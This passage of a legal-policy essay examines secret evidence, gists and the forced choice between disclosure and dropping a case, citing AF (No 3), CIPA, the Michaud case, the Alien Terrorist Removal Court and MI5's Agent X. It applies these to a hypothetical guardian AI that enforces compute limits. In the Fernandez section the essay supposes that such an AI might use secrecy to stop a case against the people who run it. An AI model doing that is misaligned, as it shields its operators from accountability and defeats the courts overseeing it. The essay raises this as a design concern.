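The people who set up a guardian AI would write its rules from scratch, so they could avoid some of these anomalies. They could base the duty to give a gist on how large the harm is and how long it lasts, so that the enforcer owed a gist for any measure that stopped a business for more than a few days. Otherwise the enforcer could escape the duty by requiring operators to apply for a monthly permit and then refusing to renew it. British ministers can similarly refuse citizenship without any guarantee that the applicant will get a gist.

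### Five possible gists

Suppose the operator in the data-centre case has twelve sites, and the enforcer believes the undeclared run took place at the northern one. The enforcer could disclose as little as a bare accusation or as much as the sensor's readings.

| What the enforcer discloses | What the operator could answer | What an evader would learn | Would it meet the AF (No 3) duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
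| 1. You broke the computing rule | Only a general denial | That the enforcer suspects this operator | No |
| 2. You carried out an undeclared training run last year | A denial, or an account of everything its sites did all year | That the enforcer thinks it found a run | Probably not |
| 3. You did it at your northern site in March | Job logs and forecasts for that site and month | Which site and month the enforcer noticed | Probably, if the defence is that the load was a weather simulation |
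| 4. The run began at 02:14 on 9 March and paused twice, and the site's power use revealed it | Also that the power went to another building, or that the sensor's clock was wrong | That the enforcer measures power, and roughly how finely | Almost certainly |
| 5. The sensor's readings | A point-by-point challenge from its own engineers | The sensor's precision, its gaps and perhaps its location | Yes, with more than the duty requires |

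The first gist resembles what the government told AE. The second looks more informative, but an operator with twelve sites would have to account for 144 site-months of computing (12 sites for 12 months each). The third reduces that to one site-month.

This extra detail can help a guilty operator. Suppose it secretly trained models at three sites and disguised the load differently at each. An accusation that mentions only one site suggests that the other two disguises worked, even if the enforcer has said nothing about sensors. Several operators could compare their gists and work out which disguises usually fail, as they could with rulings on appeal.

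An innocent operator can use the third gist to mount a strong defense. Suppose its logs show that it started a new forecast every six hours in March, or 124 times. The special advocate can take the logs into the closed hearing and check whether the power readings rise at those times. If they do, the operator has strong support for its account and still doesn't know that anyone measured its electricity.

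Secrecy may even make that support more convincing. A guilty operator that had the readings could invent a set of forecasts to fit them. Without the readings, it could still forge logs to fit its real load, but it would have to guess which features of the load the enforcer had seen.

The third gist works badly if the sensor measured the building next door. The operator's logs would disagree with the readings, and the judge might conclude that the operator had forged the logs. Like Ullah, the operator needs to know why the enforcer links it to the conduct. It cannot suggest that the cables were mixed up unless it knows that the evidence concerns electricity.

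But it doesn't need to know about 02:14. The fourth gist combines two secrets, the type of measurement and its precision, and the judge could order the enforcer to disclose only the type. The enforcer would admit that it relied on power use at the northern site in March, but keep the start time and the pauses secret.

A judge could also disclose the case in stages. The operator would get the third gist first and hand over its logs. If the logs matched the power readings, the judge might need nothing more. Otherwise, the judge would have a specific reason to tell the operator that the dispute was about electricity, and could ask it to explain the mismatch. This would be slower than giving a single gist, and the operator could infer from the second disclosure that its logs didn't match. But the enforcer would reveal its use of power readings only in cases that depended on them.

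The fifth gist would be the fairest, and an ordinary court would normally order it. The AF (No 3) duty doesn't require it, because the readings are evidence and the operator can usually answer the allegation without seeing them. The operator may still be at a disadvantage, because its engineers might have noticed that the readings dipped every night when the office next door switched off its heating, a pattern neither the judge nor the special advocate would know to look for.

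### When the allegation reveals the method

The third gist is safe only if the enforcer could have discovered the run in several ways. Suppose the operator can think of four: an employee talked, someone watched its network traffic, someone broke into its computers, or someone measured its power use. If it considers these equally likely, the accusation about March leaves a 25% chance that the enforcer has a power sensor.

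If a site has no internet connection, network monitoring is impossible and a break-in is very difficult, so the operator is left with the employee and the sensor, each with a 50% probability. If the owner also runs the site alone, only the sensor remains. What an operator would learn from the same sentence therefore depends on its site, and ranges from almost nothing to exactly how it was caught.

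Extra detail can also reveal the detection method. An employee at a site with no internet connection might have reported that a training run took place in March, but is much less likely to have noticed that it paused twice for a few seconds. If the enforcer mentioned the pauses, it would point the operator to the sensor.

The judges in *AF (No 3)* foresaw this problem. Lord Brown accepted that it would sometimes be impossible to separate an allegation from the evidence, or the evidence from the informant or technique behind it, and that national security might then have to give way to a fair hearing. Lord Hope thought that if there were many such cases, people would have to accept that the control order system was unsustainable.

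The Strasbourg court decided differently in *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010), where the duty didn't apply. Kennedy complained that the authorities might be intercepting his communications. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal told him only that it had made no finding in his favour, which could mean that there had been no interception or that any interception was lawful. The court accepted this because even a redacted document would have revealed whether there had been any interception. But Kennedy was trying to find out whether the state had secretly done something to him, whereas a data-centre operator whose chips have stopped already knows what the enforcer has done.

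The enforcer could try to protect the sensor by making the gist vaguer, for example by accusing the operator of a run between January and March instead of in March alone. This makes it harder to match the accusation to a particular run. A company can often answer an allegation that would be too vague for a person, because a data centre's logs may cover all three months, while few people could say where they were on every one of those days. A vaguer date doesn't protect the sensor if the owner works alone at a site with no internet connection, since any accusation about the site's computing would point to the same method.

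In that situation, though, the suspension has probably already revealed most of the secret. The owner ran one hidden computation, told nobody, and then lost the use of the chips, so the owner will look for a sensor with or without a gist. When the enforcer objects to a gist, the judge should therefore ask what the owner would learn from it beyond what the punishment has already revealed.

Sometimes a gist will still reveal a great deal to the operator. An operator with several hidden runs, or one that suspects an employee of informing, may not know which run the enforcer noticed or how. If the gist would reveal this and the operator can't defend itself without it, the AF (No 3) duty forces the enforcer to either disclose its secret or drop its case, even if the operator's guilt is certain.

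## When no safe summary is possible

An enforcer that can't safely summarise its case must disclose the secret, concede the point the secret bears on, or drop the case. Conceding helps when the secret affects only part of the dispute. Suppose the data-centre operator has learned that a power sensor was involved and asks for its calibration records, hoping to prove that the sensor's clock was wrong. The enforcer could keep the records secret and accept that its dates may be a day out. The operator would get the fact it wanted, and the enforcer would have to win without precise timing.

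### How courts force the choice

The US Supreme Court imposed a version of this rule on prosecutors in *Jencks v. United States* (1957). A jury had convicted Clinton Jencks, a union official, of falsely swearing that he was not a Communist. Two paid FBI informers had testified against him, and his lawyers wanted the informers' reports to the FBI. The court held that the government must hand over the reports or drop the prosecution. The government could decide whether releasing the reports or leaving a crime unpunished would hurt the public more.

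The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 set out a procedure for reaching that decision. Congress was worried about "graymail", in which a defendant who knows secrets threatens to reveal them at trial unless prosecutors drop the charges. Under CIPA, the defence must give notice before trial of the secrets it expects to reveal. The judge then rules on whether they are relevant and admissible, which removes the threat from secrets that have nothing to do with the defence.

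If a secret is relevant, prosecutors can offer a substitute, either a summary or a written admission of the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability" to make a defence. An admission that the sensor's clock may be wrong by a day would probably pass this test if the operator wanted the records only for timing. It would fail if the operator's engineers also needed the records to check whether the sensor had measured the wrong building.

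If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the charges unless a milder sanction would serve justice better. For example, the judge can dismiss only some of the charges, decide a disputed issue against the government, or strike out a witness's testimony. Prosecutors can appeal before the sanction takes effect, so they know what sanction they face before deciding whether to keep the evidence secret.

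Section 8 of Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 creates a similar choice in civil cases. When a judge doesn't let a minister withhold a document, or orders a summary, the minister can still refuse to provide it. If the material might help the other side, the judge can then order the minister to abandon a point or make a concession. Otherwise, the judge can stop the minister from relying on the material.

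The British rule is weaker than CIPA because the judge can't order the release of anything that would damage national security. The government faces the choice over such documents only where the AF (No 3) duty also applies.

### A prosecution dropped to protect a method

In February 2015 the FBI took control of a hidden website that distributed images of child sexual abuse. Users reached it through a network that concealed their internet addresses. The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks and used software to identify people who logged in. According to prosecutors, the people it identified included Jay Michaud, a school administrator in Washington state.

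Michaud's lawyers asked for the software's complete code. They wanted an expert to check whether it had done more than the search warrant allowed, and whether it could have left his computer open to someone else, who could then have put the images there. The FBI offered part of the code and a record of the data the software had collected, but not the part that had got the software onto his computer. An agent compared this part to the way someone unlocks a front door, which shows nothing about what the person did inside the house.

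The comparison is reasonable if the software did only what the FBI described. The defence wanted to test that description, and an expert who has seen only part of a program can't easily rule out that the rest did something else. But nobody had shown that the software had planted or altered anything, and defence lawyers have an incentive to ask for whatever the government least wants to release.

In February 2016 the judge, Robert Bryan, ordered the government to disclose the code. After the government privately explained its reasons for secrecy, he concluded in May that Michaud had a right to examine the code, but that the government had a good reason not to produce it. He therefore excluded the evidence the software had produced and what the police had found by following it up. The government appealed, but in March 2017 it asked to drop the charges, telling the court that disclosure was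 "not currently an option". It reserved the right to charge Michaud again if it could release the code before the time limit for prosecution ran out.

The public never got a verdict, so Michaud either escaped punishment for a serious crime or never had the chance to prove his innocence. The public may also have lost a security fix. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had asked the judge to make the government tell it about any flaw the FBI had used, because the hidden network's browser shares much of Firefox's code, but Bryan refused.

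The FBI kept its method secret without losing most of its other cases. Prosecutors had charged more than a hundred other people after the same operation, and most judges who considered similar requests for the code denied them. If every judge had ruled as Bryan did, the FBI would have had to either disclose the code or give up all the prosecutions from the operation.

### The Alien Terrorist Removal Court

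Congress tried to soften this choice in 1996 when it created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court, which can deport foreigners from the United States using classified evidence. The government brought its first case there 30 years later, in the summer of 2026, against Nazira Haji Zada, a 47-year-old Afghan who had lived in Texas as a lawful permanent resident.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026) describes the law's unusually detailed rule about summaries. The judge reads the classified evidence in private, and the government submits an unclassified summary. If the summary is "sufficient to enable the alien to prepare a defense", the accused receives it and the hearing goes ahead. If it isn't, the government can revise it once. If the judge rejects the revision too, the hearing normally ends.

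The government also faces a lower standard of proof than usual. It needs only "probable cause" for the judge to accept its application, and at the hearing it must prove its allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Just Security's *How the Alien Terrorist Removal Court Could Be Good* (2026) notes that ordinary immigration judges require "clear and convincing" evidence. The essay still describes the special court as better in some respects, because its five judges are federal judges with lifetime appointments, whereas immigration judges work for the Justice Department.

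### From application to deportation

The Justice Department filed its sealed application on 15 July 2026. At a closed hearing the next day, Chief Judge Joan Ericksen asked how Haji Zada's alleged conduct matched the parts of the law the department was using. The answers persuaded her that the government "could benefit from the opportunity for more thoughtful consideration", according to the order, which Vladeck reproduces in *239. The Alien Terrorist Removal Court*. She gave the government until 22 July to add to its application, which she later granted.

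FBI agents arrested Haji Zada at her home on 28 July and flew her to Washington. Two days later the court held its first public hearing, which Beck (2026) attended and described in *Dispatch*. Judge Ericksen asked the government's lawyer, Hayden O'Byrne, to explain the allegations in "plain English". He answered that she was an "alien terrorist", and when the judge asked for more, he said almost the same thing. Asked a third time, he read out the unclassified summary.

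It alleged that Haji Zada had pledged loyalty to the Islamic State (ISIS), worked to indoctrinate her children, and supported a plan by her son and son-in-law to commit a mass shooting on Election Day 2024. Both men had pleaded guilty to related crimes, but prosecutors had never charged her with any.

The summary is more informative than a bare accusation of terrorism, but much of it would be hard to answer. To answer a claim that they pledged loyalty, a person needs to know roughly when, to whom and in what words. The woman's lawyer, Matthew Farley, complained that the summary ran to "just a few paragraphs", and Beck thought the account of how she had supported the plot was murky.

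The claim that she had signed a contract to sell the family home was easier to investigate. NOTUS's *A Judge Demanded More Info From the U.S.* reports that defence lawyers in the criminal case traced the FBI's account of a sale to the son-in-law's online messages, which he later admitted were false. Property records show that the family still owns the house. The records don't refute the allegation, because she might have signed a contract that fell through, but the example shows how much a defence can do with one concrete detail.

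The government gave a much less specific reason for secrecy. It told the court that the evidence had to stay classified because it posed a risk to national security, according to NPR's *Alien Terrorist Removal Court deports legal US resident to Afghanistan* (2026). That is close to the wording of the legal test, and it doesn't identify what the government was protecting. It could have been an informer, an intercepted conversation or a foreign agency's trust, and a lawyer would argue differently about each.

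Ericksen wanted more, and told O'Byrne that she would expect a specific reason for protecting each classified item and that she planned to follow "a CIPA model". Her approach would have moved the court closer to criminal procedure, although she stressed that its cases are civil.

### Who could read the classified file

The 1996 law provides for a "special attorney", a security-cleared lawyer much like a British special advocate. A special attorney who reveals the classified evidence to the accused or to any other lawyer on the accused's side risks a fine or at least ten years in prison.

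Just Security interprets the law as requiring a special attorney only for permanent residents whose hearings go ahead without an adequate summary. Under that interpretation, an accused person who got an adequate summary would have no cleared lawyer. Vladeck and Beck describe the right more broadly, as belonging to any permanent resident before this court.

Ericksen seemed inclined to give Haji Zada more than the narrow reading would. She said that cleared defence lawyers had a right to the classified material and that she would need a "pretty strong reason" to change her mind. One of the two public defenders already had clearance. That lawyer could then have read the file and kept representing the accused, as at Guantanamo.

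The government declined to hand over the file without a court order. On 7 August the defenders wrote that they would have to argue for her release "completely blind". Three days later Ericksen cancelled the next day's hearing and gave the government until 14 August to set out "all unclassified facts" it was using to justify her detention, list each classified item, and explain why showing that item to her lawyers would endanger national security.

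Secrecy also covered ordinary documents. The government had given the defence 177 pages at the first hearing. A court order let the government mark sensitive parts of its disclosure, such as personal or financial details, as "confidential", but it marked all of the electronic material that way. In *Request for Public Filing*, Farley and Petras (2026) had to ask the judge's permission to publish a motion because it quoted one passage from a grand jury transcript.

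On 17 August Ericksen set a release hearing for 27 August and said she would hear the constitutional objections separately. She held neither hearing. On 20 August, *Order Continuing Release Hearing* (Ericksen, 2026) postponed the release hearing at both sides' request. In documents dated the same day, Haji Zada agreed that she was an "alien terrorist" and waived her right to contest her detention and removal, and Ericksen ordered her deportation. The government agreed not to use the admission in a criminal case. It announced on 11 September that it had deported her.

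Her lawyers said that by consenting she was not endorsing the court, which they expect a judge to strike down as unconstitutional. Her decision may have had little to do with the strength of the evidence, since she had been in jail for more than three weeks and contesting the case could have kept her there for months. But she had a strong reason to resist. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Activates Long Unused Deportation Court* (2026) that a woman labeled as ISIS would be in particular danger under the Taliban, who regard ISIS as an enemy, and the court had no power to grant her asylum.

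The judge therefore never decided whether the summary was good enough, and the government never had to choose between revealing its secrets and giving up its case. ABC News' *Afghan woman whose case was the first for a long-dormant court* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the agreement avoided a test of both the court's authority and the allegations. The rule on summaries can't be tested until someone refuses to settle.

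An operator might settle for similar reasons. If its chips sit idle during an appeal at a cost of $2 million a week, it may prefer to pay a $10 million fine rather than spend six months arguing about whether the enforcer's summary is adequate, even if it would win. The forced choice puts pressure on the enforcer only if the appellant can afford to wait for the judge to impose it.

### Going ahead without a summary

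The 1996 law has an exception that can free the government from the choice. Even if the judge rejects the revised summary, the hearing can continue if the judge finds that both the accused's continued presence in the country and giving the accused a summary would probably cause serious harm. In each case, the harm must be serious and irreparable harm to national security, or death or serious injury to someone.

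If the judge makes both findings, the accused learns only that no summary is possible, and the government can still rely on the classified evidence. O'Byrne raised this exception at the first public hearing. Ericksen told the department to put its argument in writing.

When a permanent resident has had no summary, an appeals court can re-examine the facts instead of having to accept the trial judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong. But a person who isn't a permanent resident gets neither that review nor a special attorney. Vladeck thinks the case for a special attorney is strongest for people who have substantial legal ties to the country but no green card.

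The first finding is also partly circular. To decide that Haji Zada's presence was dangerous, the judge would probably have had to rely on the same secret evidence she wanted to contest. The more alarming the file looked, the easier it would have been to proceed without letting her explain it.

The second finding is more useful as a check because it requires the judge to consider the summary itself, apart from how dangerous the accused is. Telling the data-centre operator that it is accused of an undeclared run in March would rarely cause irreparable harm. If a judge took this condition seriously, the enforcer could use the exception only where the bare allegation revealed an irreplaceable method.

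### Who bears the cost of secrecy

The forced choice is meant to discipline the enforcer. As with public interest immunity, an agency that may lose its case has to decide whether keeping the secret matters more than winning. Before accusing anyone, it also has a reason to prepare evidence that it can show in court. Axios' *Trump DOJ's new deportation path* (2026) suggested that the removal court may have gone unused because the law requires more disclosure than the government wants to give. If so, the rule on summaries constrained the government long before anyone applied it, although doubts about the court's constitutionality may explain the delay just as well.

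The discipline fails if the agency doesn't want the conviction. In 1988 an independent prosecutor charged Joseph Fernandez, a former CIA station chief in Costa Rica, over a secret operation to supply rebels in Nicaragua. The judge ruled that Fernandez needed certain classified facts for his defence and rejected the prosecution's proposed substitutes. The Attorney General refused to release the facts, so the judge dismissed the case in 1989. The government could therefore prevent a trial about its own operation, even though the prosecutor wanted one. A guardian AI might similarly use secrecy to stop a case against the people who run it.

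Even when the agency wants to win, much of the harm from disclosure falls on the public. Suppose ten operators a year start dangerous runs despite the penalties. The enforcer finds four of them while its sensor is secret, but only one once operators know about it. Disclosing the sensor to punish one operator would therefore let three more runs a year escape detection. An enforcer that wanted only to find as many runs as possible would drop the case, as the FBI did with Michaud.

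But other operators would notice. If all four accused operators demanded the readings, and judges ordered disclosure each time, the enforcer would have to drop all four cases. It would still detect 40% of the runs, but the expected penalty would be zero. An enforcer that is never willing to defend a method in court can still use it to decide where to look, and may be able to interrupt a run, but the method will soon stop deterring anyone.

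This gives a guardian AI a stronger incentive than losing a single case does. It would need either methods that still work after they are disclosed or other evidence to prove what the secret method found.

### When one violation could be catastrophic

Under the strictest version of the rule, a court must let someone go even if the secret evidence is overwhelming. After Michaud's case ended, one more free suspect could do serious but limited harm, but a guardian AI might be enforcing a ban on building a weapon that could kill millions.

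The case for an exception can be made with numbers. Suppose the operator, if released, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. Disclosing the sensor could be worse, because it would help every other violator. An unfair hearing for one company looks like a minor harm compared with either. John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, made the general argument when the Haji Zada case began. In HSToday's *DOJ Launches First Alien Terrorist Removal Case Against Afghan*, he described the removal court as recognising that the government "should not have to choose" between disclosing secrets and letting a dangerous foreigner stay.

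The 1% figure may rest on evidence that nobody has properly challenged, but that doesn't defeat the argument. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the enforcer has identified the right operator, the expected loss is 1,000 lives.

But the same arithmetic would also justify shutting down every operator that the enforcer suspected even slightly, with no hearing at all. And if the guardian AI's few rules all concern catastrophic dangers, an exception for catastrophic dangers would cover every case it brought, so the forced choice would never apply to the enforcer with the most power.

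An enforcer that drops a case to protect its detection methods can still act against the operator. Stopping the run is urgent, but the penalty can wait. A judge could let the enforcer halt the chips for two weeks on closed evidence while inspectors examined the site, and require disclosure or a safe substitute before allowing a fine or a longer suspension. If the inspectors found that the chips were only running weather forecasts, the operator would have lost two weeks, and the sensor would still be secret.

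Such intermediate measures need someone with the power to carry them out. On 17 August, in the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's *Order* (2026), Ericksen asked what conditions might make it safe to release Haji Zada before her hearing, and which agency would supervise them. As far as Ericksen could tell, no agency within the judiciary had the legal authority to do so. Congress had provided for release without saying who would supervise the person released, which made detention the easier option. The designers of a guardian AI could avoid that mistake by appointing and funding inspectors in advance.

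Temporary measures work best when the danger lies in something inspectors can see and secure, such as a large data centre. They work badly against a person who has memorised how to make a pathogen, because two weeks of supervision won't remove the knowledge. The choice is hardest when the enforcer can neither disclose its evidence nor monitor that person. A judge who insisted on disclosure might free someone capable of killing millions, while one who didn't might indefinitely confine an innocent person who would never learn why.

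## Errors and false statements in secret evidence

A judge who confines someone on closed evidence depends on the special advocate and the judge's own questions to catch mistakes in it. People outside the hearing usually can't tell how well this works, but in a few cases the truth came out later.

### MI5 and Agent X

The best-documented case concerns a neo-Nazi informer for MI5, known in court as X. His former partner, known as Beth, alleged that he had boasted of his work for MI5 and left her afraid to report his violence. *Survivor of abuse by MI5 agent wins damages settlement*, a statement from her solicitors, the Centre for Women's Justice, says that a BBC investigation included video of him attacking her with a machete. In late 2021 the BBC planned to name X and to report that MI5 should have known he was unfit to be an informer.

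The Attorney General asked the High Court for an injunction in January 2022, and special advocates represented the BBC in the closed hearings. MI5's evidence came from a deputy director called Witness A. He said that when MI5 spoke to the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone in June 2020, it had neither confirmed nor denied that X was an informer.

This was false. MI5's head of communications, known as Officer 2, had told De Simone that X was an informer, to try to keep X out of an earlier programme. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, counted nine calls between Officer 2 and De Simone, some lasting 40 minutes or more. Officer 2 had also broken the usual silence about five other people.

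The false statement helped persuade the judge to allow a closed procedure and to hide X's role from the BBC. MI5 was arguing that confirming X's role, even without naming him, would harm national security. That argument would have been much weaker if the judge had known that MI5 had volunteered the fact to a journalist. The statement probably made no difference to the ban on naming X, which the BBC never asked the judges to lift.

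De Simone read Witness A's account and told the court that it didn't match his recollection "in various respects". The special advocates asked MI5 for its notes of the conversations. The government's lawyers replied that there were none. They said MI5 had evidently not spoken about X, since it would have recorded any decision to do so.

The advocates then sent eleven more questions, asking whether anyone had taken notes, what searches MI5 had made, how Witness A could be so sure, and whether he had spoken to De Simone himself. The answers arrived on 24 February 2022, after the judge had allowed the closed procedure and five days before the main hearing. MI5 said that Officer 2 had made no notes, that it had no policy of recording every call with a journalist, and that a statement from Officer 2 himself was unnecessary. Officer 2 later told investigators that he almost certainly had made notes,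 and MI5 did have a written policy requiring staff to record all contact with the media.

MI5's reasoning was also poor. For a missing record to suggest that nothing happened, people must reliably keep records and somebody must have looked for them. MI5 had just said staff didn't have to record such calls, and it hadn't searched for any records.

The government's lawyers also pointed out that the BBC had never claimed that MI5 confirmed X's role. De Simone could have settled the matter in one sentence, but he didn't know that anyone was asking, because the questions and answers were closed and the special advocates needed permission to discuss them with him. He first saw the exchange three years later.

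### Four bodies and one source

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the intelligence agencies, nearly discovered the truth by itself. In August 2022 its inspectors found a document authorising Officer 2 to tell De Simone about X if necessary. They concluded in a draft report, sent to MI5 in February 2023, that MI5 had told him. MI5 denied this in October. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, stood by the draft in December, but MI5 denied it again in more detail, and IPCO accepted the denial in its final report in March 2024.

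Meanwhile Beth had brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and MI5 used Witness A's evidence there too. According to *Beth v Security Service* (Singh, 2025), the tribunal's own lawyer read the correspondence between IPCO and MI5 in the closed file. She didn't pursue the point because she thought she couldn't challenge IPCO's conclusion. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled that MI5 could keep refusing to say whether X was an informer, partly because the High Court had already accepted MI5's assessment.

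The tribunal relied on the High Court and its lawyer relied on IPCO, but the High Court and IPCO had both relied on MI5. The tribunal may have felt that it had several independent reasons to believe Witness A, when they all rested on the same denial.

In November 2024 De Simone told MI5 that he was going to report the truth. The government's lawyers replied that MI5 stood by everything in Witness A's statement, and asked for evidence. On 13 December MI5's legal team listened to a recording of one of the calls at the BBC's offices. By then the false statement had stood for almost three years. If De Simone had not recorded the call, a judge might have had to choose between his word and a senior MI5 officer's.

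The inquiries that followed repeated the original mistake. MI5 investigated its own staff, and the Home Secretary and the head of MI5 appointed an outside lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, to conduct a review. Neither inquiry asked De Simone for his account before concluding that nobody had deliberately misled the courts. The government then gave the High Court an open version of Jones's report, which MI5 and Jones both called fair and accurate. It opposed showing the closed version to the special advocates, who received it only after the judge made clear he was likely to order its release. The open version had left out IPCO's entire investigation, including the period when the commissioner believed that MI5 had told De Simone.

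In July 2025 Carr and colleagues ruled that they couldn't rely on either inquiry and recommended a new one by IPCO. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings of that inquiry, which were considerably worse for MI5. Officer 2 had known throughout what he had done and had failed to report it. Other people in MI5 also knew that he had told De Simone. He had never had proper authorisation, despite the document that the inspectors found. IPCO was itself a victim of the deception it investigated, which is a little awkward, but it had less reason than MI5 to be lenient.

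### Settlement and contempt

MI5 settled Beth's claim in March 2026 with a private apology and confidential damages. The tribunal had set aside its 2024 ruling, but because of the settlement it never decided whether MI5 had failed to protect her.

A person who knowingly gives a court false evidence can be guilty of contempt. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any officer would not be in the public interest. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the judges left the police free to pass evidence of other offences to prosecutors.

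The legal commentator Green, in *Spies and judges*, finds much of the judges' reasoning unconvincing. The judges thought a fine would take money from counter-terrorism, but Green points out that courts fine water companies and charities, which could also put the money to good use. The judges also doubted that they were well placed to test the evidence, but Green regards testing it as their job. He accepts that they couldn't simply adopt IPCO's findings, which the people concerned dispute. He expects no prosecution, since prosecutors must also consider the public interest and will find it hard to disagree with the court.

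ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary announced "urgent action" in July 2026 to tighten oversight of MI5. That may make a repeat less likely, but an officer deciding whether to admit an embarrassing mistake will also notice that the courts punished nobody in this case.

### A form filled in the wrong way round

Secret evidence can be wrong even when nobody lies. In January 2005 Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, went to San Francisco airport in a wheelchair to fly home with her daughter. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the US government's no-fly list. She left the next day, but the government then revoked her visa.

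She sued in 2006. The government refused to say whether she was or had ever been on a watch list, and argued that a trial would expose state secrets. The case went to an appeals court twice before the trial in December 2013.

Judge William Alsup found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) that an FBI agent had put Ibrahim on the no-fly list by mistake in November 2004. The agent had filled in a form with a box for each of several watch lists. The instructions told agents to tick the lists that the person should not be on, but he read them the other way round. The government said that it had found and corrected the mistake, but it hadn't told her. The agent learned of it only in September 2013, when he gave sworn evidence in her case.

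Alsup found that the error could spread from one government database to the next and ordered officials to trace and correct it in all of them. The government had by then conceded that she posed no threat to national security.

A gist would have helped Ibrahim little. If the government had told her that it suspected a link to terrorism, she could have denied it, but she couldn't have guessed that an agent had misread a form. To find the error, someone had to show the agent the form and ask what he had meant by it. A special advocate could have done that in a closed hearing, but only if the government had produced both the form and the agent. Given only a summary saying that the FBI had nominated her for the list, the advocate would probably have looked for weak intelligence instead of a clerical error.

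### One passport in two cases

Errors in secret evidence can sometimes be found only by comparing the files from different cases. In 2006 the Home Office relied on evidence about a false passport in two cases before SIAC, involving Algerians known as MK and Abu Doha, but gave inconsistent accounts of the passport. Neither man could have noticed this, because neither could see the closed evidence in either case. The inconsistency reportedly emerged only because the same special advocate happened to act in both.

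SIAC strongly criticised the failure. But that advocate was appointed by luck, and the "taint check" could now prevent such an appointment by removing the lawyers most likely to notice that two files conflict. Rachel Toney was making the same kind of comparison in al-Libi's case.

### Informers in Canada

In May 2009, Canadian government lawyers admitted that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had left an unfavourable polygraph result out of a confidential account of an informer's reliability. CSIS had given the account to Simon Noël, the judge in the case of Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee who was fighting a security certificate. Ministers can use such a certificate to have a foreigner detained and deported on partly secret evidence. The special advocates had already questioned CSIS witnesses in closed hearings without knowing about the polygraph result.

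CSIS had thought the polygraph worth giving, so the judge should have known that it had gone badly before deciding how far to trust the informer. The informer may still have been honest, because polygraphs are a poor way to detect lies, and Canadian criminal courts don't admit their results as evidence of whether a witness is truthful. Noël concluded that the CSIS witnesses hadn't meant to deceive him, but he gave the special advocates access to the informer's own file so they no longer had to rely on a summary. He upheld the certificate in 2010, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed with that result in 2014.

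Similar problems with informer evidence came to light in the case of Hassan Almrei, a Syrian whom Canada had detained in October 2001. In his case, though, Judge Richard Mosley found in December 2009 that the certificate was unreasonable, after special advocates had tested the closed evidence. He also held that CSIS and the ministers had breached their duty of candour because they had not fully informed the court of information that weakened their case.

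Almrei's case shows closed testing at its best, since the judge and advocates found that the secret evidence couldn't support the accusation. M's 2004 appeal to SIAC is a similar British case. But Almrei had been detained for more than seven years before his release in early 2009, and a court had upheld an earlier certificate against him after a hearing where only the judge could test the secret evidence.

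### Who held the missing fact

In most of these cases, somebody knew the fact that would have exposed the error, but the procedure kept that person from seeing the evidence. De Simone knew what Officer 2 had told him. The FBI agent knew which lists he had intended. In the passport case, the necessary information was in two files that the system normally kept apart.

In the MI5 case, the special advocates identified the right issue within three weeks and asked almost exactly the right questions. Carr and colleagues praised their role in bringing the facts to light. But advocates and inspectors who suspected the truth "were met with clear denials" and had no evidence to rebut them. Tougher cross-examination of Witness A might not have helped, because he said he sincerely believed what he had been told. The useful witnesses were Officer 2, whom MI5 chose not to call, and De Simone.

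In the data-centre case, the operator is in De Simone's position if its logs show that a neighbouring building was using the power. The calibration engineer may be in the same position as the FBI agent. A special advocate who meets only the enforcer's spokesperson will not hear from the operator or the engineer.

### How often is secret evidence wrong?

The known cases don't show how common serious errors are in secret evidence, because nobody knows what share of errors come to light. Suppose people have exposed four serious errors in 1,000 closed cases. There were about eight such errors in total if half of them come to light, but about 400 if only one in a hundred does.

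The count of successes is incomplete too. A special advocate may discover a mistake that is recorded only in a closed judgment, or the government may drop the point before the judge rules on it. Journalists and appeal courts pay more attention to scandals than to routine hearings, so the published cases could make closed procedures look worse than they are.

Estimating the error rate requires checking cases that nobody has complained about. The US Justice Department's inspector general did something close to this in 2020 for the FBI's applications to a secret court for surveillance warrants. Auditors compared a sample of applications with the files that were supposed to support them. They found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all 25 applications whose files they could review, with an average of about 20 per application. The department later judged very few of these errors to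 be material, so the count is better evidence of carelessness than of wrongful surveillance. The sample wasn't random, and comparing an application with its file can't reveal errors in the file itself, such as the one on Ibrahim's form.

Two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 errors in a set of cases and another finds 15, with 10 errors on both lists. The second team found half of the errors the first team found. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 15 errors are half of a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25 different errors, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both teams to see, for example because both read the same mistaken summary.

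### Making the enforcer volunteer bad news

British public authorities already owe the courts a duty of candour. They must disclose everything relevant, including whatever damages their own case, and must not mislead by leaving things out. Singh considers the duty especially important in closed proceedings, where the other side can't point out what is missing. But courts depend on the authorities to police themselves, and MI5 owed this duty throughout. IPCO found that lawyers had never explained the duty to the officers whose information went into the witness statements, because the lawyers assumed the officers understood it.

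The July 2025 judgments made the duty more specific for "corporate" witness statements, in which one official speaks for an organisation. The statement must now identify the person who supplied each fact and explain how confident that person is. That person should read and confirm the relevant passage, and the official should say whether anybody has tested it. Under these rules, Witness A would have had to admit that his claim rested on another man's memory of phone calls 19 months earlier, with no notes to support it. The rules also clarify who is responsible if the evidence is false.

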